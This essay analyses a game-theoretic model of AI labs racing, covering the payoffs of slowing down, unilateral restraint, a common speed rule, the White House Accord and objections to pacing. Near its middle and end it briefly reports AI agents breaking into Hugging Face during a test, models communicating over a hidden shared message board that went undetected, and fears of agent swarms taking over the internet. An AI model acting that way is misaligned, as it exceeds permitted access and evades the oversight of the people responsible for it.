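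A catastrophe at any of the three labs ruins them all. If there isn't one, each lab keeps its existing business and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving first improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance, compared with one in three when all three labs are level.

To see why nobody slows down, suppose each lab's business is worth $100 billion and the prize is worth $300 billion. (The dollar amounts are invented, but the proportions are Gan's.) With equal chances, a place in the race is worth $200 billion if there is no catastrophe. All three labs are putting half of their compute into research, and one considers finishing a month later:

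- Its chance of the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%. That costs it $5 billion, or 2.5% of the value of its place.
- It receives its money a month later, which costs another 0.25%.
- The danger to the whole industry falls, which makes its place worth about 2.75% more.

The gain and the losses cancel out, so the lab has no reason to slow down alone. If all three labs finished a month later, no lab's chance of winning the prize would change. Each would lose only the 0.25% and would gain about 8.3% from the lower danger. A rule that applies to all three is attractive because it removes the fear of falling behind.

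| | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

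At the assumed rate, the lab's compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end even a 0.06% research share is more than the lab's entire compute at the beginning.

For three racing labs, Gan assumes a 75% danger and a 50% research share. His model calculates the table's other dangers and research shares from these and his other assumptions. The 75%, the 18 months and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the 50% himself, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would settle on it. We can therefore use the model to estimate how much difference a common rule would make if those assumptions were about right, but not to find out how dangerous AI is or how hard labs are racing.

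### What would it cost to hold back alone?

Gan also fixes one lab's research share and lets the other two respond. The last column of the table below follows from his formulas.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one lab holds back | Catastrophe if all three do | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
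| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

If one lab nearly stops its research, the danger falls 27% as much as it would if every lab followed the same rule, and that lab almost certainly loses the prize.

Smaller steps would reduce a lab's expected payoff much less. By the same formulas, cutting its research share from 50% to 10% or even 5% would lower the payoff by less than 5%, because a better chance of avoiding catastrophe makes up for most of the lost chance of winning. Cutting the share to 0.06% would lower the payoff by about a fifth. Managers who believed the danger was 75% could therefore show a good deal of restraint, even alone, without losing much, while those who thought the danger was negligible would see only a lower chance of winning.

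In Gan's model, labs care about where they end up after the takeoff period, not what they earn from customers along the way. But real labs need that revenue to pay their bills. Anthropic has large compute payments to make and gets most of its revenue from recent models, so if it slowed down, it might run short of money long before a takeoff period ended. A lab that did less research could use the spare chips to serve customers it now turns away, but this would help only as long as its models remained good enough to attract them.

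### Where the result fails

The model breaks down if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month at a dangerous stage is riskier and labs have more reason to get through it quickly. If the contest is as strong as in the main example, labs would put every chip they could into research.

It also breaks down if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Labs would then race at the assumed speed or faster even if being early won them nothing, because they are impatient and ignore the losses they impose on each other. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, and the chance should be higher with one.

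At an intermediate danger of 25%, a common rule still cuts the danger to 3.8%. But the prize then accounts for less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule on average, compared with about two thirds in the main example. If safety knowledge doesn't build up with time, waiting only prolongs the danger, so neither the racing labs nor whoever sets a common rule would choose to slow down.

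Each lab in the model also picks one research share and keeps it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed, and they find a stable pattern in which the leader sometimes waits. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower races until it draws level. The leader may lose its lead this way, but it doesn't fall behind, provided that the follower also holds back once they are tied. Greater danger and faster progress in safety both make this pattern easier to sustain.

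According to Gan's paper, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. Actual publication falls well short of this, because labs release findings late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

### What Anthropic will and won't do alone

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). More than 1,300 computer scientists eventually signed.

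In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He worried that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

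His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

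Anthropic committed to taking the first step without other labs, but not to slowing down without them. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus the same way, finding that everything beyond the evaluators has to apply across the industry.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), is more specific about what the law should require. It proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken other voluntary first steps. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

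A company can be sincere in asking for this speed limit even while telling investors, on Mowshowitz's reading, that it will lose unless its AI systems learn to build better ones. In Gan's model, a lab can prefer that everyone slow down and still prefer to race if nobody else will. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would say the same things, since asking for a rule restricts the company very little until somebody passes one. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

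Amodei thinks one company can still change how the others behave by setting an example, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Example could well work for embedded evaluators or published safety methods, which rivals can copy without giving up much. It is less likely to work for speed, because a rival that copied Anthropic's restraint would give up some of its chance of winning.

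The evaluators might still help with pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Evaluators inside every lab could help rivals respond sooner, if they were free to report what they found.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

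1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards.
2. An internal team that checks these controls.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure problems are fixed.

Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to set standards. It is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated its goal as already achieved (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

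Gan applied his model to the accord and concluded that it won't slow the race, since each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could make development safer by getting labs to put more effort into safety. But if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would feel able to go faster, and their research share would rise from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

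The signatories left open the possibility of turning their commitments into law. A law would make the audits binding, but each company would still choose its own pace.

Gan's calculation doesn't measure how well auditors would do their job. They might uncover problems serious enough for a board to delay an AI model, which would slow that lab in a way the calculation doesn't allow for. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings, so rivals would have little assurance that anyone had slowed down.

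### Objections to slowing down

Some critics agree that the race is dangerous but object to who would control the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company is winning and was preparing to sell shares when he called for a slower pace. Karpf doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. Others, including the writer Cory Doctorow, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms. An equal limit on research would preserve any lead the largest companies already had, and a newcomer needs research more than they do. The labs might also break competition law if they agreed on a limit among themselves, which is one reason Amodei wants the government involved.

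A more basic objection is that people would die during a delay whom earlier AI could have saved. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 255 million would die during the 51 months that Gan's common rule adds. If earlier AI would have saved all of them, the delay would have to reduce the chance of killing everyone by more than about 3 percentage points to be worthwhile. Gan's rule easily meets that threshold if the danger is 75% or 25%, but somebody who puts the danger at 2% would reasonably object to the delay.

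The value of slowing down also depends on timing. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A lab that had slowed down then might have fallen behind its competitors before anyone could make good use of the time.

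Foreign competition is probably the hardest practical problem for a purely American rule. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by only about four months, so foreign labs could take the lead early in a delay of several years. Even a 12-month delay, which cuts the danger from 75% to 47% in Gan's example, is three times as long as that gap. Gan's model leaves out foreign labs. They might slow down too, to the extent that they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

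Any rule also needs a way to detect cheating. Under Gan's strictest rule, OpenAI could use only about 1,000 of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 for capability research. If it secretly used 1% of its chips, or about 17,000, his formulas imply that it would finish almost two years before its rivals and have roughly a three-in-four chance of winning the prize. Inspectors would have to detect those extra research chips even though chips can switch between research and serving customers at any time.

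A looser rule would be easier to check, because a lab would gain less from a small violation. Still, even the companies don't always know what is happening on their own machines. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company detected this only after the attack on Hugging Face.
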